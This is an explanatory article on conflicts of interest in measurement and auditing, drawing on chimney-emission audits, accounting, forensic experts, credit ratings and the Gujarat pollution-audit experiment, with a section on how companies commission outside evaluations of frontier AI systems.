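# Conflicts of interest when those who commission, staff or carry out a measurement have a stake in its result

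## What counts as a conflict of interest in a measurement?

A conflict of interest arises when someone who commissions, staffs or carries out a measurement stands to gain or lose by its result. For example, a factory may have to show the authorities once a year that its chimney keeps within the legal limit for dust. The factory chooses the laboratory, negotiates and pays the fee, and may choose another laboratory the next year. Even if the technician reads her instrument honestly, her employer has a reason to prefer a low number, because a high one could lose it a customer. The authority that receives the report can't easily tell whether that reason affected the result. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their pollution auditors on similar terms.

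Armies that test weapons they hope to field face a similar problem, as do international agencies that assess a hazard in which their members have a stake. The newest case is artificial intelligence (AI), where companies ask outside organisations to test their systems for dangerous abilities before release.

### Primary and secondary interests

Dennis Thompson of Harvard University distinguished primary from secondary interests in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and much of the later work rests on that distinction. A primary interest is whatever professional duty puts first. For medicine, Thompson's *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2004) lists the health of patients, the integrity of research and the education of students. A secondary interest is something else the professional wants, such as money. A conflict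 of interest is a set of conditions in which judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by the secondary one.

In a measurement, the primary interest is an accurate result, and the laboratory's fee is a secondary interest. In Thompson's account, such secondary interests are usually legitimate and may be a necessary part of professional work. They do harm only when they influence a judgement more than they should.

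In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, adopted a slightly different wording, which appears in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. The committee defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that "creates a risk" of undue influence. This wording clears up a common confusion by making clear that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest actually sways anyone.

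Pointing out a conflict of interest therefore does not accuse anyone of misconduct. The committee treats it as a finding about the situation, not the person's character. If a gift or a shareholding does distort someone's judgement, the committee regards that as a different offence, such as scientific misconduct or a kickback, that calls for different procedures. So evidence of a conflict is not evidence that a result is wrong, and whether conflicts do change results has to be shown separately.

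People in this position often object that they should be judged by their motives or the quality of their work, not by their circumstances. The National Academies' committee answers that outsiders can rarely establish motives, because research involves many small decisions, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. It adds that most people who depend on the work cannot assess its quality, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. This second answer applies especially to measurements, because an authority that could easily check the chimney reading itself would have little need for the factory's laboratory.

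Conflicts also differ in severity, which the committee judges by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the professional has. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone holds the professional to account. A laboratory that earns half its income from one factory has a more severe conflict than a laboratory with five hundred clients. A standard method that leaves little room for choice lowers the risk, as does effective review by people with no stake in the result.

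The committee distinguishes conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two duties compete for priority, as when a doctor must keep a patient's secret but the patient has a contagious disease. Similarly, an AI evaluator who discovers that a system gives usable instructions for a weapon has a duty to report the finding and a duty not to spread the instructions, so withholding the details may be right. The distinction can be hard to apply in practice, because a company that dislikes a finding could give the same reason for not publishing it.

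### Commissioning, staffing and measuring

An interest can sit in three different roles. One organisation may fill all of them, or three may divide them.

| Role | Who fills it in the chimney case | Decisions that usually go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The factory, which orders the test | The question, the choice of evaluator, the budget and the deadline; often also access and publication; the pass mark, unless a law or regulator fixes it |
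| Staffing | The laboratory's managers | Who does the work, with what training, and who gets promoted or sent back next year |
| Measuring | The technician | The method in its details: where and when to sample, how to treat an odd reading, how to word the findings |

Whoever controls the object being measured primarily controls access to it. The factory decides who climbs the chimney and how much the plant produces that day. When a regulator commissions the test, the factory may lose the choice of laboratory but still keep much of its control over access.

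An interested party can influence a measurement without altering any numbers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, gives examples in its independence rules for government auditors. *Independence* lists forms of undue influence that include pressure to do less work in order to save fees, interference with the choice of procedures, unreasonable time limits, and interference over appointments, pay and promotion. It also lists the power to overrule auditors on the content of a report, and the threat to replace them because of a disagreement over their conclusions.

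The same rules distinguish the engaging party, which asks for an audit, from the responsible party, whose affairs the auditor examines. When a legislature orders an audit of an executive agency, the auditor must be independent of the agency but not of the legislature. This is sensible because the agency has the most obvious reason to want a clean report, but a commissioner can also have a stake, since a legislature may want a programme to fail or a ministry may want a weapon to pass. The basic rule of independence does not cover pressure from the commissioner, though GAO's list of undue influences covers some of it.

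### Money and other interests

Rules on conflicts of interest deal mostly with money. The National Academies' committee defends this focus by arguing that financial interests are easier to identify and count, so institutions can regulate them more fairly. It does not claim that money corrupts more than other interests do. It also argues that companies exert influence mainly through money, since they can pay a consultant but cannot award a scientific prize.

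Other interests are harder to count but no less common. The Office of Research Integrity, a US government body, says nonfinancial conflicts occur throughout academic research, where people seek recognition and promotion. A member of an audit team who is negotiating for a job with the organisation under audit has a more direct career interest, which GAO treats as a threat to independence. National loyalty may lead staff at a government laboratory to prefer one result when they compare a domestic product with a foreign one. An agency's mission can also give it a stake in the result. An agency that promotes a technology has a reason to find it safe, while one responsible for policing hazards has a reason to find them.

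GAO recognises a separate "bias threat", which arises from political, ideological or social convictions, including loyalty to a group or to a level of government. It also recognises a self-review threat, where auditors have to judge the results of their own earlier work. Prior public positions create a similar problem. A scientist who has told the newspapers that a technology is harmless, or a campaigner who has predicted disaster, will find it awkward to report the opposite. Critics of an industry can be interested actors too, including those who take no money from it.

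Whether a conviction counts as a conflict of interest is disputed. Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, opposes redefining the term, arguing that law and public policy have long given it a clear and agreed meaning that should be kept. Everyone has opinions, so a definition that treats every opinion as a conflict doesn't help in choosing between evaluators. But a definition limited to payments would miss the general whose career depends on a weapon and the agency whose budget depends on a hazard. A reasonable middle course is to ask whether a person or body would lose something identifiable, such as office, funding or reputation, if the measurement came out one way. A general outlook on life does not meet that test, though a public forecast made under the evaluator's name may well do so.

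### First, second and third parties

A second set of terms describes the evaluator's position relative to the object being assessed. *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, formally defines these terms. A first party provides the object or is itself the organisation under assessment. A second party has a user interest in the object, as a purchaser does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

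Under the standard, an outside consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control still performs a first-party assessment. The standard also includes regulators who protect consumers among its examples of second parties, because they represent the interests of users.

Writers on AI use the same words differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access in AI auditing, reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the audited organisation has not hired, including regulators. It calls a hired outsider "external", so the factory's laboratory would be an external auditor. *AI auditing* (2024) would class the laboratory as internal, because it counts any auditor with a contract with the audited body as internal, even the "independent auditors" whom the European Union's Digital Services Act requires. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes third-party audits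 as the work of "ostensibly independent parties" engaged for the purpose, which could include the laboratory, but it also describes external oversight as free of any contract with the audited organisation.

In the simplest usage, a third party is any evaluator that neither makes nor buys the object being evaluated. This definition does not cover who pays the evaluator, so the label cannot establish independence by itself. "Evaluator" is the general word for anyone who carries out an assessment, while "auditor" suits the narrower task of checking claims or conduct against a stated standard.

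### Independence in fact and in appearance

ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An evaluator can be independent without being impartial. For example, a campaigning organisation that nobody else controls may still care a great deal about how its tests turn out.

Auditors draw a further distinction, between independence in fact and independence in appearance. Independence in fact, which GAO calls independence of mind, means that nothing compromises the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means that no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt it. The accountancy profession asks for both. According to IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide to the international ethics code for accountants, independence of mind "is not enough". The guide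 gives the example of an audit firm whose advisory branch helped to plan a company's expansion and whose auditors must now examine the money spent on it. Those auditors may be scrupulous, but shareholders cannot see that, and they need to be able to rely on the report.

The National Academies' committee, however, dislikes rules against "the appearance of conflict of interest". In its view, a separate category of perceived conflicts suggests that only proven bias is a real conflict, and it exposes proper conduct to the suspicions of people who know little about it. The two positions are closer than they seem, because GAO's outsider is a hypothetical person with the skill and knowledge to weigh all the relevant facts, including any safeguards. An uninformed suspicion would not count. The committee likewise wants charges of conflict to rest on past experience and accessible information. Both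 approaches require the ties to be visible, because nobody can weigh a relationship that the parties keep private. GAO puts some of this into practice by having its analysts and auditors attest to their independence every two weeks, as its *Updating Government Auditing Standards* explains.

### What an evaluation of a frontier AI system consists of

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. To evaluate one, people typically give it questions or tasks and analyse its responses and actions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the steps. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. Evaluators first decide why they are testing and what they want to measure, for example the ability to answer graduate-level science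 questions. They then select tests and write a protocol, which fixes the tasks, the scoring and the wording of the prompts (the instructions that the system receives). Next they try to draw out what the system can do, which is called elicitation, because a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with a better one. Finally, they run the tests and score the answers, often with the help of another AI model. Other kinds of evaluation go beyond these capability tests. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Agentic evaluations give it long tasks in which it uses software tools, propensity evaluations estimate how likely it is to behave in a certain way, and human uplift studies compare people who have its help with people who have, for example, only an internet search. Some evaluations examine a company's safety procedures, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an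 AI model is safe* (2026) reports, and the results can lead to fixes and further tests before the company decides whether to release the system.

AI evaluation involves the same three roles, but the company often fills more of them than the factory does. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI companies, describes internal teams assessing first a system's capabilities and then its safeguards, with third parties confirming or supplementing that work "where appropriate". Some outsiders now work inside a company as embedded evaluators, with access similar to an employee's. Internal and external evaluators also have far more discretion than a technician with a dust meter. They may revise prompts over many runs, and a capable system can look weak if they do too little to elicit its abilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore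 asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

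## How can an interest change a result when nobody lies?

A measurement involves many choices, such as what to ask, whom to hire, which cases to test, how to read an unclear result and what to publish. Most of these choices have more than one honest answer, so a person with a stake in the outcome can make each one defensibly and still get a favourable result without reporting a false number. Some of these choices can skew the result even when the evaluator is unbiased.

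### Choosing the question and the yardstick

The simplest way is to ask a narrower question. A factory can ask a laboratory whether its chimney met the emissions limit on one morning in May, rather than whether it meets the limit all year. The laboratory answers correctly, and a hurried reader assumes the answer covers the whole year. Similarly, a company can ask whether an AI system gives dangerous instructions when asked plainly, but not whether it does so when somebody spends a week trying to trick it.

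*RAMESES II reporting standards for realist evaluations*, a guideline for people who assess social programmes and policies, says that funding may influence an evaluation's questions as well as its methods and conclusions. It therefore recommends that reports state who commissioned the work and why. A narrow question is not suspicious in itself, since budgets are limited and precise questions are easier to answer, but the result is misleading if the headline presents it as the answer to a broader question.

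Once the question is settled, someone has to choose what to compare, whom or what to test, and what result counts as a pass. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for medical researchers, warns that the interests of authors or funders can affect a study's design, choice of outcomes and statistical methods. It adds that government and non-profit sponsors have exerted undue influence too. A manufacturer can make a new painkiller look stronger by comparing it with a low dose of the old one, or safer by testing it on healthy young adults.

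Suppose an AI system gives a harmful answer to 4% of ordinary requests and to 30% of hostile requests, which come from people trying to trick it. If a test contains nine ordinary requests for every hostile one, the overall rate of harmful answers is 6.6%. If it contains equal numbers of each, the rate is 17%. If the rate must be below 10% to pass, the system passes the first test and fails the second. Both tests are defensible, because the first resembles everyday use and the second gives more weight to the users who matter most for safety. Fixing the mix in advance stops anyone from adjusting it to suit the results, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing the more favorable mix at the start.

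### Choosing among honest evaluators

A commissioner can also get a favourable result by choosing between evaluators, even if all of them are honest and competent. In another invented example, the legal limit for dust is 150 units and the chimney actually emits 160, so it should fail. Readings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the true value with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of them fall between 140 and 180.

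A single reading passes if it is 150 or below, which is half a standard deviation under the true value, and the probability of that is about 0.31. Now suppose the factory hires three laboratories, whose errors are independent, and submits only the lowest reading. The factory fails only if all three readings are above 150, which has a probability of 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69, or about 0.33, so it passes with probability about 0.67. It has more than doubled its chance of passing, and none of the technicians did anything wrong. The lowest of three readings averages about 143, so a typical submitted report would show a chimney comfortably within the limit.

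The same three readings would help an authority that saw them all. Their average falls below 150 only about 19% of the time, so the chimney is less likely to pass on the average than on a single reading.

The gain from choosing depends on how much honest readings differ. If the standard deviation were 5 instead of 20, one reading would pass about 2% of the time and the best of three about 7%. The gain also shrinks if the laboratories share a faulty method, because their errors then tend to be similar. But a factory may not need to pay for three readings. If one laboratory's readings are usually lower than its competitors', the factory can learn this and hire that laboratory every year.

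Skreta and Veldkamp, in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), modelled the same problem in the market for credit ratings, which grade how likely an investment is to pay out as promised. In the model, each rating agency gives an unbiased estimate, but the seller of the investment can see several ratings and publish only the best. For simple investments the agencies nearly agree, so sellers publish every rating because more information reassures buyers. Once investments are complex enough, the ratings differ so much that sellers gain by selecting among them, and published ratings become too high. More competition among agencies makes this worse, just as using five laboratories in the chimney example would raise the chance of a pass to about 0.84.

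In a column for CEPR, a European network of economists, Skreta and Veldkamp added that a seller who selects ratings may want a more complicated product, to get a wider range of ratings to choose from. They thought selection probably played some role in the inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, alongside honest mistakes and pressure on agencies. In their model, selection alone can produce a bias, but the model can't measure how much of the inflation came from it. They noted that selection moves prices only if buyers are unaware of it, since an informed buyer would discount the rating.

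### Honest judgement of ambiguous evidence

Evaluators can also become biased without noticing. Much of the argument for this concerns the accountants who audit large companies. US law requires publicly traded companies to have outside auditors check their accounts, and the companies pay for these audits.

Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2002 that honest accountants do bad audits because of unconscious bias. According to a summary by Martin, an emeritus professor of accounting, they began with the room that accounting rules leave for interpretation. In one survey, 67% of audit partners said they negotiated with at least half of their clients over how to account for various items. When evidence is ambiguous, people tend to reach the conclusion that suits them. Auditors also have reason to favour clients who can dismiss them. The article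 considered people more prone to bias when approving someone else's figures, as auditors do, than when producing their own.

In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, a statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Bazerman and Loewenstein described how people with a stake in a conclusion give more attention to information that supports it and discount information that doesn't. People are usually unaware of doing this, and even those who accept that the bias is common often think it doesn't apply to them. Bazerman and Loewenstein concluded that moral appeals and threats of punishment would fail because people can't decide to stop doing something they don't know they are doing.

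Small concessions can also build on one another. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) imagined an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass one year. When the client goes slightly further the next year, objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. By the third year the auditor is approving a clear breach of the rules, and by the fourth she and the client are hiding it together, though she never set out to lie. They offer this as a hypothesis about how an audit firm such as Arthur Andersen could have approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001.

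Economists have usually modelled the problem differently, as a choice between auditing thoroughly and colluding with the client. The disagreement matters because a large enough fine should deter an auditor who is considering collusion, but may have little effect on one who sincerely believes the accounts are fair.

### The experiments on role and bias

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can set aside a role they have been playing when asked for an impartial judgement. Their first experiment used 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms, though nine auditors later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one, a company pays $200 million for a football team that regularly loses money and owes more than it owns. The company then records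 $212 million as goodwill, an asset equal to the price minus the team's net worth.

Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor who was thinking of buying into it. Auditors in the first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, against 21% in the second group, a statistically significant difference. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not significantly. The order of the questions also made no significant difference, so the experiment did not support the idea that auditors are more biased when they see the client's figures before working out their own.

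Eight percentage points is a modest gap, but the experiment put little pressure on the auditors. They had no real client, no fee at stake and nobody to answer to. They also had reasons to be careful, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

The second experiment had 112 participants, recruited through newspaper advertisements and flyers at two universities, in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company called E-Settle, and an agent for each. Everyone received the same information. The buyer and seller stated what they thought the company was worth, their agents endorsed or revised those figures, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

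Each agent then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if their figure came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of eight professors. By then they had nothing to gain from favouring their principals, but the sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

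The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a fixed $9, some shared in their principal's gains, and some received a small fee and hoped the principal would award them "future business" worth up to $10. Acting for one side was enough to shift the agents' private valuations, and the method of payment had no significant effect on them.

A third experiment, with another 112 people, paid every agent a fixed fee and varied how well the agents knew their principals. Some never met them, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. The sellers' agents again gave clearly higher private valuations than the buyers' agents, averaging $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Closeness had no significant effect. Agents who never met their principals seemed less biased than the others, but the difference could easily have been chance.

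The agents were partly aware of their bias but greatly underestimated its size. In the second experiment they rated the influence of their role at 4.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their figures were on average $4.2 million below the experts'. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were.

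These results support part of the argument about honest auditors. People can remain biased by a role they have just played, even when they try to be impartial and would earn money by succeeding. But $3 is a small reward, and no participant risked a lawsuit or a ruined reputation, so the experiments don't show that stronger incentives would fail. They also had only 56 agents across six conditions, too few to rule out an effect of payment. The agents had advised one side in public before giving their private opinion, and some may have wanted to be consistent. They were more like evaluators who also advise the client than technicians who only take readings. The 2002 article and the 2010 paper don't count as separate evidence from auditors, because the earlier article already relied on a test of 139 auditors with five cases, according to Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*.

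Courts expect forensic experts to be impartial whichever side hires them. This is difficult to study in real trials, because lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) therefore assigned the sides themselves. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk scales, and deceived them into thinking they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for a difference in employer alone. The researchers described this as an allegiance effect among some experts, not all.

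Even after the researchers sent the experts their scores, the experts tended to think that other people were the ones vulnerable to bias. Murrie told Pacific Standard, in *Bias in the Court*, that public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and that older and younger experts suspected each other.

If bias is usually unconscious, looking for a confession or an incriminating email is a poor way to detect it, because a biased auditor will usually believe her own conclusion. At hearings in 2000, SEC commissioners asked for evidence that consulting work had corrupted a particular audit, and the accounting industry replied that there was none. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues compared the commissioners' request to asking for proof that smoking caused one patient's lung cancer. Unconscious bias shows up mainly when someone compares many judgements made under different interests, as the experiments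 did.

### Repeat business and future access

An evaluator may also think about the next contract. Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, as Moore, Tetlock and colleagues noted from earlier research, and auditors know this. Some firms discount the first audit, hoping to earn more later from higher audit fees or other services. Such a firm loses money if the client leaves early, so it has a stronger reason to keep the client happy. Some evidence suggests that these discounts make auditors more willing to give in to clients, but studies disagree.

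The career of the partner in charge of a client's account can depend on keeping that client, even when her firm is large enough to survive losing it. This is one reason why a firm's total income from a client is an incomplete measure of the conflict's severity.

The E-Settle experiment that varied the agents' pay suggests that the hope of future work affects what people tell a client more than what they privately believe. Only 17% of the agents who hoped for future business simply endorsed their principal's valuation, compared with about half of the other agents. Most of those hoping for business suggested changes instead, and 67% of their changes moved the price further in the principal's favour. They seem to have been trying to be useful, although 56% of the revisions by agents on a fixed fee also moved the price further that way.

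An evaluator that takes no fee may still need permission to return to a site, or early access to the next AI system, to do its work at all. Knowing that access is voluntary and that a company can invite someone else next time can be enough to influence the evaluator, even if nobody threatens it.

Defenders of the existing arrangements answer that evaluators also have a strong reason to be accurate, since lawsuits and a lost reputation can ruin them, as happened to Arthur Andersen. But these penalties are uncertain and may be years away, while the pressure to please a client is immediate. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues doubted that the two would balance, though they acknowledged that there was only indirect evidence on whether the power to hire and fire auditors lowers the quality of audits. We cannot tell from theory which pressure is stronger in a given field.

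### Selective publication

Even perfect measurements can mislead readers who see only some of the results. *STROBE* distinguishes selective publication of whole studies from selective publication of outcomes within a study. A company that commissions ten separate tests of an AI system and publishes only the seven favourable ones has withheld whole studies. Readers don't know about the other three tests, though every published number may be correct.

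If the factory asks one laboratory for up to three separate tests, stops as soon as one passes and files away the failures, the chimney at 160 units has the same 67% chance of passing as when the factory chooses among laboratories. Results can also be suppressed without an order from above, when a company delays a report until the product is on sale or the evaluator decides that a dull or awkward result isn't worth writing up.

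Withholding differs from the other mechanisms because the missing information already exists, so a later inspector who learns of the unpublished tests can ask for them. The inspector has no results to request if the company never investigated the awkward question.

### How much a report from an interested evaluator is worth

All these mechanisms change how much a reader should learn from a report. In an example with invented rates, a reader thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and then receives a favourable report. A disinterested evaluator reports favourably on 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. An interested evaluator, who would benefit from a pass, reports favourably on 99% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones.

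In a hypothetical group of 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, the disinterested evaluator gives favourable reports to 95 of the safe systems and 10 of the unsafe ones. Since 95 of those 105 reports are right, a favourable report raises the reader's belief that a system is safe from 50% to about 90%. The interested evaluator gives favourable reports to 99 of the safe systems and 60 of the unsafe ones. Only 99 of those 159 reports are right, so a favourable report raises the reader's belief from 50% to only about 62%.

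Unlike a favourable report, an unfavourable one is stronger evidence when it comes from the interested evaluator. The disinterested evaluator condemns 90 unsafe systems and 5 safe ones, while the interested evaluator condemns 40 unsafe systems and 1 safe one. Dividing the unsafe count by the safe count gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a report supports the conclusion that a system is unsafe rather than safe. The ratio is 18 for the disinterested evaluator and 40 for the interested one.

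| | Disinterested evaluator | Interested evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable report if the system is safe | 95% | 99% |
| Favourable report if the system is unsafe | 10% | 60% |
| Belief in safety after a favourable report | about 90% | about 62% |
| Likelihood ratio of a favourable report, for safety | 9.5 | 1.65 |
| Likelihood ratio of an unfavourable report, for danger | 18 | 40 |

An unfavourable report is stronger evidence when it comes from the interested evaluator, because she almost never condemns a safe system. But she misses 60 of the 100 unsafe systems, compared with only 10 for the disinterested evaluator.

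This second result is more fragile than the first. If the interested evaluator wrongly called 3 safe systems in 100 unsafe instead of 1, her likelihood ratio would fall from 40 to about 13, below that of the disinterested evaluator. A report against interest is especially strong evidence only if the interest suppresses false alarms more than true ones. A campaigner who has predicted disaster has the opposite interest, so an all-clear from that campaigner would deserve more attention than an alarming report.

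The interested evaluator's 60% need not come from bias in her own judgement. In the chimney example, a clean chimney that emits 140 units passes a single reading 69% of the time, while the chimney at 160 passes 31% of the time. If only the best of three readings counts, they pass 97% and 67% of the time. The cleaner chimney is therefore about 2.2 times as likely as the other to pass on a single reading, but only about 1.4 times as likely to pass on the best of three. An authority that doesn't know about the other two readings will give the report too much weight.

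### Is it a fallacy to judge a finding by its source?

One objection is that none of this should matter, because a finding is true or false whoever paid for it. Judging a claim solely by its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, as the chapter *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) explains. A dust reading doesn't become wrong because the factory paid the technician. Rothman (1993) made the complaint more forcefully by titling a medical journal article *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science*. More recently, according to The New Republic, the cardiologist Lisa Rosenbaum argued that an unreasonable prejudice against researchers with ties to drug companies discourages useful work with industry.

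An interest cannot refute a finding, but the source of a claim can affect how far to trust it. The Logic of Science's *The genetic fallacy* (2016) gives the example of a witness who testifies as an expert without any credentials. A lawyer who points this out commits no fallacy, because the court is relying on the witness's expertise. Attacking a source is fallacious only if the source has no bearing on whether the claim is trustworthy.

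Like the court, a reader of a measurement often sees only a number and a short description of the method, and has to trust the evaluator for everything else. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, a paper on how agencies assess chemicals, points out that the public documents are rarely good enough to show whether a sponsor deliberately biased a study. It therefore recommends treating sponsorship as a risk of bias, which lowers confidence in a study without excluding it. The worked example supports the same approach, since the report was still informative even though a belief of 62% is well short of 90%.

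The source of a result matters less when readers can see more of the work behind it. Elliott (2014), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility*, describes a debate over whether to treat financial conflicts as a reason for suspicion or to judge research solely on its scientific quality. The second option is more attractive when the data, methods and all attempts are open, because a critic can then rerun the analysis. Suppose openness cut the share of unsafe systems that the interested evaluator reports on favourably from 60% to 20%. A reader's confidence that a system is safe after a favourable report would rise from about 62% to about 83%. If a competent outsider reproduced the whole measurement, the original evaluator's interest would hardly matter.

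Readers can use published data to spot a convenient comparison or a doubtful reading of the evidence, but the data won't show them that a third laboratory wrote a report the factory never mentioned. Publishing the data also helps only if someone with the skill and time examines them. A reader who doesn't know whether anyone has done so still has reason to ask who paid for the work.

Readers can also discount an interested party's claims too much. In experiments by Barnes and colleagues that The Psychologist describes, accusations of past misconduct made a researcher's claims seem equally suspect whether or not the accusations concerned the evidence in question. Allegations of a conflict of interest also had a strong effect. Such an allegation is easy to make, and the person making it may have an interest of their own. The fair discount depends on how often interested evaluators actually report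 differently, which only measurements in the field can establish.

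## How large is the effect where it has been measured?

In pollution control, medicine, factory inspection and finance, researchers have compared evaluators who have a stake in the result with evaluators who don't. In most of these comparisons, the two groups tend to examine different things, which could also explain why their results differ. An experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat comes closest to removing that problem. The researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors, and had someone else repeat the auditors' measurements.

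### The pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons to sample the air and waste water. The rules contain some safeguards. Auditors need relevant degrees and a certificate that the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, renews every two years. A firm may audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can withdraw its certificate for inaccurate reports.

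*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all said before the study that the audits were unreliable. Factories that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a full audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 to carry out. Some auditors therefore probably reported readings they had not taken.

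The experiment covered 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions of Gujarat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the reform, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the audit firm a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which was enough to do the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings for the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days later. The colleges never audited factories of this class, so they had no audit clients among them to lose.

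In the second year the researchers also tied the fee to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors there that this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with back-checks under both systems.

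The problem is clearest in readings of dust from boiler chimneys, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% were above it. In the back-checks, 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit. If the auditors' readings had clustered just under the limit because factories were complying as cheaply as they could, the back-checks would have clustered there too. The back-checks also included more very low readings than the audits did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to report narrow compliance by default than to sample properly, so some false readings made clean factories look dirtier.

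The last three rows of this table cover eight air and water pollutants together. The figures for the reformed system in those rows follow from the researchers' regression estimates.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, in audits | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, in back-checks | 19% | 14% |
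| All readings within the limits, in audits | about 85% | about 67% |
| All readings within the limits, in back-checks | about 56% | about 62% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the auditors' dust readings still clustered below the limit more than the back-check readings did.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory the researchers had assigned to them than at one that had hired them. The reform therefore changed how the same firms behaved, beyond any effect of replacing bad auditors with better ones. When the researchers compared these firms' audits directly with back-checks, the estimated improvement was somewhat smaller and no longer statistically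 significant, because they had far fewer pairs of readings.

The factories under the reform also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. The standard deviation here measures how widely back-check readings of a pollutant varied, and for some pollutants it was large. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, it was 203 milligrams per litre at factories that did not send their waste water on for further treatment, compared with a legal limit of 30.

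Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. A few extremely high readings under the old system enlarged the estimate. Capping those readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had reasons to think they were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

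The regulator's penalties help explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

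Much of what the experiment detected was fabrication by auditors who sold reports for less than the laboratory work would have cost. The gap of 29 percentage points therefore does not measure unconscious bias or the selective but honest choices described in the previous section. An evaluator who actually runs the tests may distort the result much less, or in ways that a repeat reading would not reveal.

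### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so their experiment measures only the combined effect. Auditors may have become more honest because they feared back-checks or because they no longer worried about losing a customer, and the results could look the same either way. Testing every combination of these three parts and the accuracy bonus would have required 16 groups of only about 30 factories each. The researchers judged their sample too small even to test each part separately.

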